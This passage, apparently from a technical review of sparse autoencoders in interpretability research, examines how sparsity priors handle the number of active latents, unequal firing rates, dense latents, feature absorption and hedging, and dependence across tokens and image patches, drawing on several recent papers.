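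In the middle row, the causes were correlated and fired at different rates, which violates BatchTopK's assumptions, but with the right average count it still found every direction. However, the data had no noise, so the true dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly and the prior has little influence on the result.

When L0 is too high, at 18 for example, the true dictionary still has zero error, but other dictionaries can match it by using the spare latents. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't single out the true one. This problem is easier to repair than an L0 that is too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder ended with the correct directions, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

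### Looking for the right count

Without known causes to compare against, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for traces of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents carry a part of the same cause, their directions become more alike. For two unit-length directions that contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared cause, and are otherwise perpendicular, the cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents,

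$$c_{\text{dec}} = \binom{M}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

One trains autoencoders at several values of L0 and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the simulation with 50 causes, the minimum was at an L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true value when the causes overlapped slightly because they had to share 40 dimensions.

The signal was less sharp on language models. The team trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum for Llama, but for layer 5 of Gemma it rose steeply at low L0 and was almost flat over a wide range above that. In both cases, the steep rise began just below an L0 of about 200. The latents also did best at about that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few latents at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for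 ruling out values that are too low.

Gao and colleagues also found that single latents get better at recovering known concepts as $K$ rises, up to a point. But simple token patterns described the latents less well at higher $K$, so the best $K$ depends on how quality is measured.

If 200 is about right, many published autoencoders are far too sparse. Most of the open autoencoders Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100. Bussmann and colleagues compared their autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right value for that layer at 200 to 250. At such low counts, part of BatchTopK's lower error could come from more effective mixing.

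A value of 200 is still not an estimate of how many causes are present. A dictionary with too few latents has a lower best L0, because some causes have no latent. In a simulation with 25 latents for the 50 causes, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent causes were present on average. Noise should lower the best L0 too. In the earlier example with 32 causes per input, an L0 penalty matched to the true rate would activate only about 14 latents, because the weaker causes can't be distinguished from noise.

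There may also be no single right value for all latents. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, most projections of the activations onto the dictionary directions were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of large projections had appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0 on the classification tasks. In the simulation with 50 causes, their L0 also stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. (These used a tanh penalty instead of L0, so the thresholds may not deserve all the credit.)

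## How often each cause fires: equal rates against observed frequencies

L0 penalties and TopK both correspond to priors that give every cause the same firing rate, yet the latents of a trained autoencoder fire at very different rates. This can happen because a MAP estimate need not look like a typical draw from the prior.

Suppose two latents fire 20 times in total over 100 inputs. If both have rate $\pi$ and fire independently, every particular pattern of 20 firings has the same probability, $\pi^{20}(1-\pi)^{180}$. There are about 560,000 times as many patterns with ten firings each as patterns in which the first latent has all 20, so draws from the prior tend to be balanced. But MAP estimation compares individual patterns, regardless of how many similar ones exist, so it will choose a lopsided pattern over a balanced one if the lopsided pattern reconstructs the inputs even slightly better.

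In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the same point about the loss. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s firing rate in a batch and $\bar p$ is the average rate over all $M$ latents, the average L0 penalty per input is

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i = \lambda M \bar p.$$

One latent that fires on 10% of inputs therefore receives the same total penalty as 100 latents that each fire on 0.1%. TopK treats them similarly, since $K$ fixes only the sum of the rates.

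Training can thus produce codes that are extremely improbable under the prior. If an autoencoder has 131,000 latents and an average of 70 are active per token, then under the equal-rate prior each latent fires about 534 times in a million tokens, and nearly all of them fire between 430 and 640 times, but a latent that is active on 10% of tokens fires 100,000 times in the same number of tokens.

### The rates that trained autoencoders show

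Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents in autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues by how often they fire, from most to least. The rates closely followed a Zipf curve ($R^2 = 0.982$), in which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, as with words. For activations of GPT-2's size, the rate of the latent with rank $i$ was approximately proportional to $1/(i+6.8)$, compared with the usual fit of $1/(i+2.7)$ for English words.

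With 32,768 latents and 32 active on average, the most frequent latent on this curve would fire on about 49% of inputs, the 100th on 3.6%, the 1,000th on 0.38% and the 10,000th on 0.04%. About 31 latents, a thousandth of the dictionary, would fire on more than 10% of inputs and account for a fifth of all firings.

Counts on other models show the same imbalance. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at most about 80 of 131,000 JumpReLU or TopK latents fire on more than 10% of tokens. Yet 80 such latents would supply at least 8 of the roughly 70 active on an average token. *Latent Terms* (2026) also reports Zipfian vocabularies in dense retrievers, which are models that turn text into vectors for search.

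These are the firing rates of latents, and the underlying causes may occur at different rates. Ayonrinde suggests that features could follow a Zipf curve for the same reason words do, but also considers whether training alone could produce the curve. In that explanation, latents that happen to fire often at the start receive more updates, become more useful and then fire even more often. Latents beyond about rank 20,000 fired less than the curve predicts, which Ayonrinde attributes to the same feedback in reverse.

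Rare causes may also be missing from the dictionary altogether. In a synthetic test with known causes, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent causes, about 9% of the total. A histogram of firing rates from such an autoencoder would contain almost no information about the other 91%.

### Are frequent latents artefacts?

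Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on more than about 10% of tokens. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, and for some time nobody knew whether they reflected something in the language model or were a by-product of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

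This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence that each one matches a cause. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents. So the subspace seems real, but the autoencoder's choice of directions within it looks partly arbitrary. Sun and colleagues accept this possibility. Because dense latents are often active together, a different set of directions spanning the same subspace can reconstruct it equally well. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of sparse features.

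Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A cause that is always present and can take either sign would produce this pattern in a non-negative autoencoder. Suppose its value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the noise has standard deviation 1. With a threshold of 3, each of the two opposite latents would fire on about 28% of inputs, even though the cause is present on all of them.

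Sun and colleagues also looked for the functions of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU autoencoders:

- Some latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. This information is relevant at every token, so a dense representation makes sense.
- Some pairs in the middle layers seem to track which of a text's topics is currently active. Steering along one of these directions pushed the model's output towards the topic associated with it in that text. A language model judging the outputs found 2% to 5% of them unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.
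- For about 40% of the dense latents on layer 25, more than a fifth of the encoder direction's length lies in a subspace that has little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing some of these directions changed how uncertain the model's predictions were.
- Another 20% on that layer promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter.

In early layers, some dense latents also distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. But across all layers, these categories explain less than half of the dense latents. It seems safe to conclude that some causes are present on a large share of tokens, and that a prior with the same low rate for every cause is wrong about how often they occur. It is still unclear how many such causes there are.

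### A separate rate for each latent

The obvious alternative is a spike-and-slab prior in which latent $i$ has its own rate $\pi_i$, fitted to the data. If the latent fires on $N_i$ of $N$ inputs, its on-off pattern adds

$$-N_i\ln\pi_i - (N-N_i)\ln(1-\pi_i)$$

to the negative log prior. One more firing replaces a term $-\ln(1-\pi_i)$ with $-\ln\pi_i$, so it costs $\ln\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$. This is the rarity part of the inclusion cost. The thresholds in the table also include the 3.00 that a uniform slab of width 20 adds, with noise of standard deviation 1. The last column assumes magnitudes like those in the running example.

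| Firing rate | Rarity cost of one firing | Threshold, including the slab | Appearances of the cause that switch the latent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7.60 | 4.60 | 41% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 3.90 | 47% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.22 | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.45 | 62% |

Above 50% the rarity cost is negative, because the latent's absence is then the surprising event.

With these thresholds, about 1% of each latent's firings are due to noise. If all four latents shared the threshold of 3.90, each would detect 47% of its cause's appearances, and about 17% of the rarest latent's firings would be due to noise. When the dictionary is known, assuming the wrong rate therefore does only moderate damage to the codes, because the threshold depends on the rate only through the square root of a logarithm.

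The effect on which dictionary training prefers could be larger. The rate that minimises the cost of a given on-off pattern is the observed one, $\pi_i = N_i/N$. Substituting it and dividing by $N$ gives the average cost per input,

$$\sum_i H(\pi_i), \qquad H(\pi) = -\pi\ln\pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi).$$

$H$ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the latent fires. Its slope is the rarity penalty $\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, which falls as the rate rises, so $H$ is concave. For a fixed average L0, the total entropy is therefore highest when all rates are equal and falls as they spread out. Ten latents that each fire on 1% of inputs have a total entropy of 0.56 nats per input, whereas one latent that fires on 10% and nine that never fire have a total of 0.33, although the L0 penalty is the same in both cases.

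A prior with fitted rates therefore favours explanations with a few very frequent latents. This becomes a defect if taken too far. A latent that fires on every input has no entropy, so if only rarity were penalised, training could use a fixed set of always-active latents without penalty, and the code would no longer be sparse. Olshausen had a similar worry about fitting a separate penalty strength to each image coefficient. The slab gives some protection against always-active latents, because each firing still adds a magnitude penalty of 3.00.

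### A penalty on frequent latents

Smith and colleagues went in the opposite direction and changed JumpReLU's loss to make frequent latents more expensive. They added a term proportional to the mean squared firing rate, with a scale $p_0$ that sets where the new term takes over. In the notation used here, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right).$$

This penalty is almost the same as L0 for latents that fire much less often than $p_0$, and it grows with the square of the rate for those that fire much more often. Its second derivative in each rate is $2\lambda/p_0$, which is positive, so the penalty is convex. The next table, which leaves out the slab, compares the added penalty for one more firing under each rule, with $p_0 = 10\%$ and the strengths chosen so that all three give the same value at a rate of 1%.

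| Firing rate | Fitted rates | L0 | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7.60 | 4.60 | 3.87 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 4.60 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.60 | 42.1 |

Smith and colleagues kept the linear term because, for a given mean rate, penalising only the squared rates amounts to minimising the variance of the rates. That would remove rare latents as well as frequent ones and leave a histogram bunched around the mean.

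The autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and left the rest of the frequency histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders.

A plain average of interpretability scores over latents showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues preferred to weight each latent by its firing rate, because a plain average can hide a few uninterpretable latents that account for most of the reconstruction. With this weighting, the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU, although gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. The weighting suits someone who wants to read the code of a typical token, but it also favours any method that removes frequent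 latents, whether or not those latents were correct.

Smith and colleagues worried that the frequency penalty might split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. Suppose that four copies replace a latent that fires on 40% of inputs, and each copy covers a different quarter of its firings. The reconstruction and the L0 penalty stay the same. With $p_0 = 10\%$, the frequency penalty falls from $2.0\lambda$ to $0.8\lambda$, while the entropy cost rises from 0.67 to 1.30. So the frequency penalty rewards the split even if the original latent matched a single cause.

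A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's post that describes the method, objected that the method didn't seem principled. The frequent latents might be directions in a dense subspace or in a common feature with several dimensions. Splitting them could then improve the interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's real features. The commenter also asked why the spread of the rates should matter, rather than just the mean. The standard sparsity loss at least relates to description length, the amount of information needed to specify the activations.

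In one reply, the team conceded it was "pretty plausible" that something pathological was happening, and explained that they had released the idea without further checks because they were not continuing this line of work. In another, they defended ad hoc training methods, saying these often work well in machine learning, provided that the evaluation measures what one cares about. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet that condition.

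Description length supports a stronger objection than the commenter made. If a coding scheme treats all latents alike, the length of the message identifying which ones fired grows in proportion to the number that fired, as the L0 penalty does. A scheme adapted to the actual rates has an average length of $\sum_i H(\pi_i)$. Under this scheme, spread in the rates makes the message shorter, so description length gives a reason to prefer unequal rates.

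The frequency penalty is easier to defend as a preference for readable codes than as a claim about causes, namely that high rates are improbable. An ordinary prior on a latent's rate contributes one term for the whole dataset, whereas the penalty applies on every input. For example, a beta distribution with a mean rate of 0.1% adds about 105 to the negative log prior when a latent's rate is 10% instead of zero. At 2.20 per firing, the penalty adds that much after about 48 firings, and a latent with a 10% rate fires 100,000 times in a million tokens.

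Sun and colleagues present their results as a challenge to such penalties. Rajamanoharan co-wrote both papers, and the DeepMind post had already listed among its doubts the possibility that frequent latents are meaningful.

### Setting the rates in advance

Other methods build an assumption about rates directly into training. Ayonrinde treats the choice of active latents in a batch as the allocation of a fixed budget. In TopK each token selects its $K$ strongest latents. In a Feature Choice autoencoder each latent selects the tokens on which its value is highest, and the latent with rank $i$ gets a quota of

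$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

tokens. Ayonrinde set $\alpha$ to 1 and took $\beta$ from a fit like the one above. The matching prior fixes every latent's rate and makes all ways of meeting the quotas equally probable. The number of active latents can still vary between tokens.

Training starts with the same activation rule as BatchTopK. An auxiliary loss gives extra training signal to latents in the least frequent quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. The quotas apply only in a final round of fine-tuning.

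On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Feature Choice autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity. Loss recovered was also more than 10 percentage points higher with Zipf quotas than with equal quotas. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that natural features fire at unequal rates. However, if both versions started from a dictionary trained without quotas, its features already fired at unequal rates, which favoured the Zipf version.

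Ayonrinde reports no dead latents, even with 34 million latents, but the experimental setup only describes dictionaries up to 32 times as wide as GPT-2's activation dimension, or about 25,000 latents. A quota forces every latent to fire, so the absence of dead latents doesn't show that each one represents a cause.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control the rates through the encoder's offsets. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group a target frequency. The first target might be 10%, and each later target is half the previous one. The loss contains only the reconstruction error. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm lowers the offset of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the offset of any that fires on fewer than one input in a million.

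The targets are upper limits, since nothing pushes a latent's firing rate up if it lies between one in a million and its target. The highest limit is also loose. With 32,768 latents in ten groups, about 3,300 could fire on up to 10% of inputs, whereas 31 latents exceed that rate on the Zipf curve above. The method therefore assumes much less about the shape of the distribution than Feature Choice does.

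Chen and colleagues prove that bias adaptation recovers all the true directions when each activation vector is a noiseless sum of a few directions with non-negative coefficients, even if there are more directions than dimensions. The proof also requires other conditions, analyzes a simplified version of the algorithm, and relies on a wide network for a good starting point. They describe the version with groups as an improved empirical variant, so the theorem supports controlling firing rates through biases more than it supports any particular set of target rates.

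In experiments on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the grouped version matched TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and its latents were more consistent across random seeds. Chen and colleagues assume that a feature with a single meaning "should not appear too often", but they set a lower limit on the offsets so that a latent that represents a very common feature isn't stopped from firing. Several latents in the trained autoencoders fired more often than the highest target.

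## Causes that occur together or persist: the independence assumption

A prior can have the right rate for every cause and still be wrong about which causes occur together. The L1, L0 and fitted-rate priors are all products with one factor per latent, so their negative logs are sums with one term per latent. A code with active latents for "Paris" and "France" therefore has the same prior density as one with active latents for "Paris" and "volcano", if the latents' values and firing rates match. TopK also treats the two codes alike, because both have two active latents.

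To favour one pair over another, the negative log prior would need a term for pairs. If $s_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

$$\sum_i \eta_i s_i - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

A positive $J_{ij}$ makes the penalty for activating both latents smaller than the sum of their separate penalties, and a negative one makes it larger. The standard losses have no such term. Fixing or targeting the number of active latents does make them depend on one another, but in the same way for every pair.

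The losses also add up over inputs, so the implied prior is a product over tokens or image patches. BatchTopK's shared budget and Smith and colleagues' frequency penalty are partial exceptions, since both link the inputs in a batch. Neither depends on how close together tokens are in a text or patches are in an image.

### When one cause implies another

Suppose a general cause, "animal", is present on 10% of inputs and a specific one, "dog", is present on 1%. "Dog" never occurs without "animal". Both have strength 5 when present, there is no noise, and their directions $d_g$ and $d_s$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The correct dictionary contains both directions. Another dictionary keeps $d_g$ but replaces $d_s$ with the merged direction $(d_g+d_s)/\sqrt2$, which covers both causes at once. The inclusion penalty is 7.59, as for the uniform slab of width 20.

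| | Correct dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on an animal that isn't a dog | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active on a dog | 2 | 1 |
| L0 penalty on a dog | 15.18 | 7.59 |
| Sum of latent values on a dog | 10 | 7.07 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. Each time a dog appears, the merged dictionary avoids the penalty for one active latent, which makes its code 1,980 times as probable under the prior. An L1 penalty is also lower for the merged dictionary, because its latent values have a smaller sum. TopK has no penalty, but merging frees a slot that another latent can use to reduce the error.

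With the merged dictionary, the "animal" latent no longer fires on dogs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and attribute it to optimising for sparsity when features form a hierarchy. In their main test, which was on spelling, they trained linear probes to detect each first letter from a language model's activations, then looked for latents that detected the same letters. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction carried the information about the first letter. They checked for absorption in hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing the width or sparsity wouldn't solve the problem.

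Absorption is hard to notice from the inputs that activate a latent, because they all look right. The errors are in the inputs that should activate the latent but don't, and researchers seldom look at those. A wider dictionary can worsen absorption because it has room for more specific latents.

A prior that encoded the implication from "dog" to "animal" would give a smaller penalty when both are present. With fitted rates and independence, the rarity of "dog" adds $\ln 99 = 4.60$ to the negative log prior and the rarity of "animal" adds $\ln 9 = 2.20$, for a total of 6.79 relative to an input with neither. But both are present on 1% of inputs and neither on 90%, so the correct figure is $\ln 90 = 4.50$. Given "dog", the presence of "animal" adds no further penalty, but specifying its strength still adds 3.00 if the prior lets that strength vary over a slab of width 20. Some incentive to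 merge the two therefore remains unless the prior also encodes the relationship between their strengths.

Under fitted independent rates, the average negative log-probability of the on-off pattern is 0.381 nats for the correct dictionary and 0.359 for the merged one. Under a joint distribution fitted to the patterns, it is 0.358 for both, since every pattern in one dictionary corresponds to exactly one pattern in the other. A prior that captured this joint distribution would therefore remove the advantage of merging, but it would not favor the correct directions. An independent prior seems to favor merging because the merged latents are very nearly independent and the true causes are not.

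Merging only works this well if the strengths stay in proportion. Suppose they vary independently around 5 with standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise has standard deviation 1. One merged latent for both causes then leaves an average half squared error of $\tau^2/2$. This is smaller than the penalty $\eta$ saved by using one latent instead of two if $\tau < \sqrt{2\eta}$, which is the hard threshold of 3.90. When the strengths vary more than this, merging can still lower the total loss on inputs where they happen to be close. A token's first letter never changes, so its strength may vary little between appearances of the token, and absorption may therefore be unusually easy to find in spelling.

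### An artefact of the reconstruction error

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes another kind of mixing to the reconstruction loss rather than the prior. This mixing appears when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are causes and the causes are correlated.

The simplest case has one latent and two causes with perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of strength 1. The latent fires whenever the first cause is present, which is on 20% of inputs. The second cause has no latent of its own and is present in half of the inputs that contain the first cause and in 10% of the others.

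If the latent has the correct direction $d_1$ and the offset accounts for the average, the squared error is 0.148. The direction $d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$ lowers it to 0.122, because the second cause is on average 0.4 higher when the first is active. The latent fires on the same inputs with either direction, so the L0 penalty is the same. With directions scaled to length 1, the L1 penalty is slightly higher for the mixture, because the latent's value rises from 1 to 1.08.

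Here the noise includes the second cause and so depends on the code, a dependence the likelihood doesn't allow for. Hedging is therefore better described as a failure of the noise model than of the prior. Hedging also differs from absorption in how it responds to the width of the dictionary. In this example a second latent would remove the reason for mixing, and Chanin and colleagues found that hedging was more severe in narrower autoencoders. In the absorption example the autoencoder already has a latent for each cause.

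When a latent's direction includes a component of another concept, the direction alone doesn't show whether absorption or hedging put it there. The firing pattern is more informative, because absorption stops a general latent from firing on some inputs that contain its concept, while hedging can change a latent's direction without changing when it fires.

### Successive tokens

Dependence between inputs is easier to measure than dependence between causes, because the activations are observable. For text, the product form makes the codes of successive tokens independent and gives every position the same distribution. As Lubana and colleagues point out, the number of active causes therefore has the same distribution at the first token and the five-hundredth. Under an L0 prior, the count can vary from token to token, but its distribution cannot drift upwards over the course of a text.

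The team compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To see how activations spread out at each position, they collected activations from many texts, scaled them to length 1, and estimated the effective dimension

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i(t)^2},$$

where $\lambda_i(t)$ is the share of the total squared length along the $i$-th principal axis at position $t$. If $k$ axes share the length equally, the effective dimension is $k$. It rose steadily with position in both models. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, it stayed nearly flat.

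This is good evidence that positions don't all have the same distribution. It doesn't establish Lubana and colleagues' further interpretation, that later tokens need more concepts to explain them, because the measure describes variety across texts. If each text has exactly one active cause at some position, drawn with equal probability from 100 perpendicular ones, the effective dimension is 100 even though every code has an L0 of 1. Later tokens may well contain more causes, since more context has accumulated, but rising effective dimension could also mean that texts start out alike and diverge.

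The codes also seem far from independent. The similarity between a token and those 5 to 20 places before it changes with position. In another test, the team projected each activation vector onto the span of the preceding ones, and 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would happen by chance, because Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activation dimensions and 500 unrelated directions would capture about 22% of evenly spread variance, or more if the variance is concentrated. The projection also uses the current vector to choose the best combination of earlier ones, which is easier than forecasting the current vector from the earlier ones alone.

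### A budget below the local dimension

Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an autoencoder reconstructs well with too few active latents, nearby points must have different supports. Here "too few" means that the autoencoder uses $K < m$ latents near a point where the activation vectors lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface.

The proof is by contradiction. If all the points in a neighbourhood had the same support, their reconstructions would lie in a flat space of $K$ dimensions. But the points spread out in $m$ directions, so some of the reconstructions would be poor. The statement in the paper's main text also includes the case $K = m$, which the proof doesn't cover. A flat two-dimensional patch is a counterexample, since two latents can follow it without any change of support. The required accuracy depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because a fixed support makes only a small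 error over a very small one.

The paper proposes that support switching explains why autoencoders break up smooth structure, such as the days of a week described in a conversation. But the theorem concerns the budget and would hold for an isolated input. A prior that linked successive tokens while keeping the same small $K$ would face the same contradiction. Allowing a larger budget where the surface has more dimensions would help.

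### Separating the predictable from the new

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each token's code into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

An attention layer produces the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted combination of codes from earlier tokens, with weights influenced by the current token. A standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code $z_{n,t}$ from whatever remains. The assumption of independence over time applies only to the novel code, so the total codes can be correlated. The team acknowledges that the novel parts may not be independent either.

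They trained this model and ordinary autoencoders on a billion tokens and found similar reconstruction errors. On web text, the model's normalised squared error was 0.139, the same as BatchTopK's. It was lower on stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly higher on code (0.152 against 0.149). These comparisons aren't at equal sparsity, because nothing limits the number of active latents in the predictable code. In one trained model, about 2,000 latents took part in the predictable code, but their joint activity was simple, with an effective rank of 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code.

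To test whether the two parts capture different time scales, the team used a Fourier transform to split each story's activations into slow and fast components. The table shows how similar each component is to each code, where 1 means that they arrange the tokens in the same way.

| | Predictable code | Novel code | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow component | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.35–0.37 |
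| Fast component | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The predictable code also did well on tasks where context matters:

- In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Ordinary codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so that every "and" ended up together.
- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable code linked the words according to the correct reading. Ordinary codes followed the misleading one.
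- In 1,000 chat conversations, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and traced a smooth path through each conversation. A measure of how much the path twists was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes.

Some of the smoothness comes from the design, since a weighted average of past codes must change slowly. Training only the predictable part produced rougher paths, so the design doesn't guarantee the full effect. Still, I would not count these tests as independent confirmation of the prior.

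The more telling test changed the language model's behaviour. The team gave the model random walks on a 3 × 3 grid whose nodes were arbitrary words, so that it could learn the grid only from context. A plot of the predictable codes showed the grid. Replacing the last token's representation with a second node's shifted the model's next-word predictions to the second node's neighbours for 4 of the 9 nodes. The same replacement with other codes failed for all 9 nodes.

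The predictable part supplies 74% to 80% of the reconstruction's length, which Lubana and colleagues describe as in line with the 80% figure from the projection test. But a large share of the length does not imply a large share of the variance. By itself, the predictable part explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains about 65%. Even a version trained with the predictable part alone explained only 29% to 40%.

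Temporal Feature Analysis changes both the prior and the encoder, which has access to context, whereas an ordinary encoder sees one token at a time. The gains could therefore come from this access rather than from the prior. Keeping the ordinary encoder and putting the temporal assumption into the penalty would separate the two effects. Lubana and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. They also report that the predictable part did not dominate in a late layer of Llama, and speculate that the assumptions of ordinary autoencoders may suit late layers.

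### Neighbouring patches of an image

Because of the product form, shuffling an image's patches and their codes in the same way leaves the loss unchanged. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proves this from the fact that reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. An ordinary autoencoder's loss therefore doesn't favor a latent that covers a whole dog over latents that cover scattered pieces of it, if both explain the activations equally well.

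Activations from DINOv2, a vision model, depend on how an image's patches are arranged. A patch's true neighbours explain more of its activation vector than the same number of random patches from the same image. This comparison is cleaner than the projection test on text because the random patches control for both chance and the image's general content.

The paper proposes a prior that splits each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, which neighbours tend to share, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small details. Its negative log is, up to a constant,

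$$\lambda_S\sum_i\|s_i\|_1 + \lambda_R\sum_i\|r_i\|_1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i\sim j}\|s_i-s_j\|^2 + \kappa\sum_i\|r_i\|^2 - \sum_{i\sim j}\|r_i-r_j\|^2\Big],$$

where $i\sim j$ runs over pairs of neighbouring patches. The smooth part pays for differences between neighbours, and the local part gets a discount for them. Without the term in $\kappa$, large contrasts would have unlimited reward, so the paper sets $\kappa$ just high enough to keep the bracket from becoming negative.

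In the experiments on real images, each patch away from the border has 12 neighbours, so $\kappa$ is about 16. If a latent with value 1 is active on a single patch, the bracket is 12 in the smooth part and about 4 in the local part. If it is active throughout a large region, each patch inside the region adds nothing in the smooth part and about 16 in the local part. The prior therefore favours coding regions in the smooth part and isolated details in the local part. With $\mu = 0$, the prior is again an ordinary product over patches.

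Spatial-SAE is an autoencoder trained with these penalties. It estimates a patch's smooth code only from the neighbouring patches, then encodes the remainder locally. It uses separate dictionary latents for the two parts.

### Recovery on synthetic images

The synthetic test used 16 × 16 grids of patches and 256 known causes in 32 dimensions. Some causes covered smooth areas and others small spots, but the data didn't come from the assumed prior. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better than the ordinary autoencoder in 300 matched comparisons for each activation function.

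| Activation function | Match with the true causes (MCC) | Correct supports (F1) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

The win rates for matching the true causes average 96%, which corresponds to the headline result of improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings.

Much of this advantage comes from the inputs rather than the prior. In the synthetic experiments, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the activations as separate inputs, which nobody has for a real model. In another 159 configurations with TopK, a model with the separated inputs but no spatial penalty beat the ordinary autoencoder in 98% to 99% of cases.

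A fairer comparison uses models with the same inputs, with and without the penalty. At the weakest of three strengths, the penalty improved the match with the true causes in 96% of configurations and the supports in 91%. At the strongest, these figures fell to 64% and 79%. The penalty alone raised F1 by at most 6.9 percentage points. The spatial prior therefore helps when the data have spatial structure, but less than the headline result suggests, and only if its strength is about right.

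The 300 comparisons also used only 128 latents for the 256 causes. Hedging is likely under these conditions, and the experiment can't show how much of the ordinary autoencoder's trouble came from the independence assumption.

### Recovery on real images

The true causes are unknown for DINOv2, so the paper used ADE20K, a set of scene images with a label for every pixel. For each labelled class, it compared the latent that detected the class best with a supervised linear probe, dividing the latent's F1 score by the probe's. Every autoencoder had 3,072 latents, with about 16 active per patch.

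| Activation function | Normalised F1, ordinary | Normalised F1, spatial | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2% | 41.4% |

Concept detection improved by 4 to 8 points, while the variance explained fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. The spatial latents also scored higher in blind ratings by a language model. The loss in reconstruction was greatest for fine detail. The ordinary autoencoder explained 11 percentage points more of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image, and 37 points more in those that change quickly.

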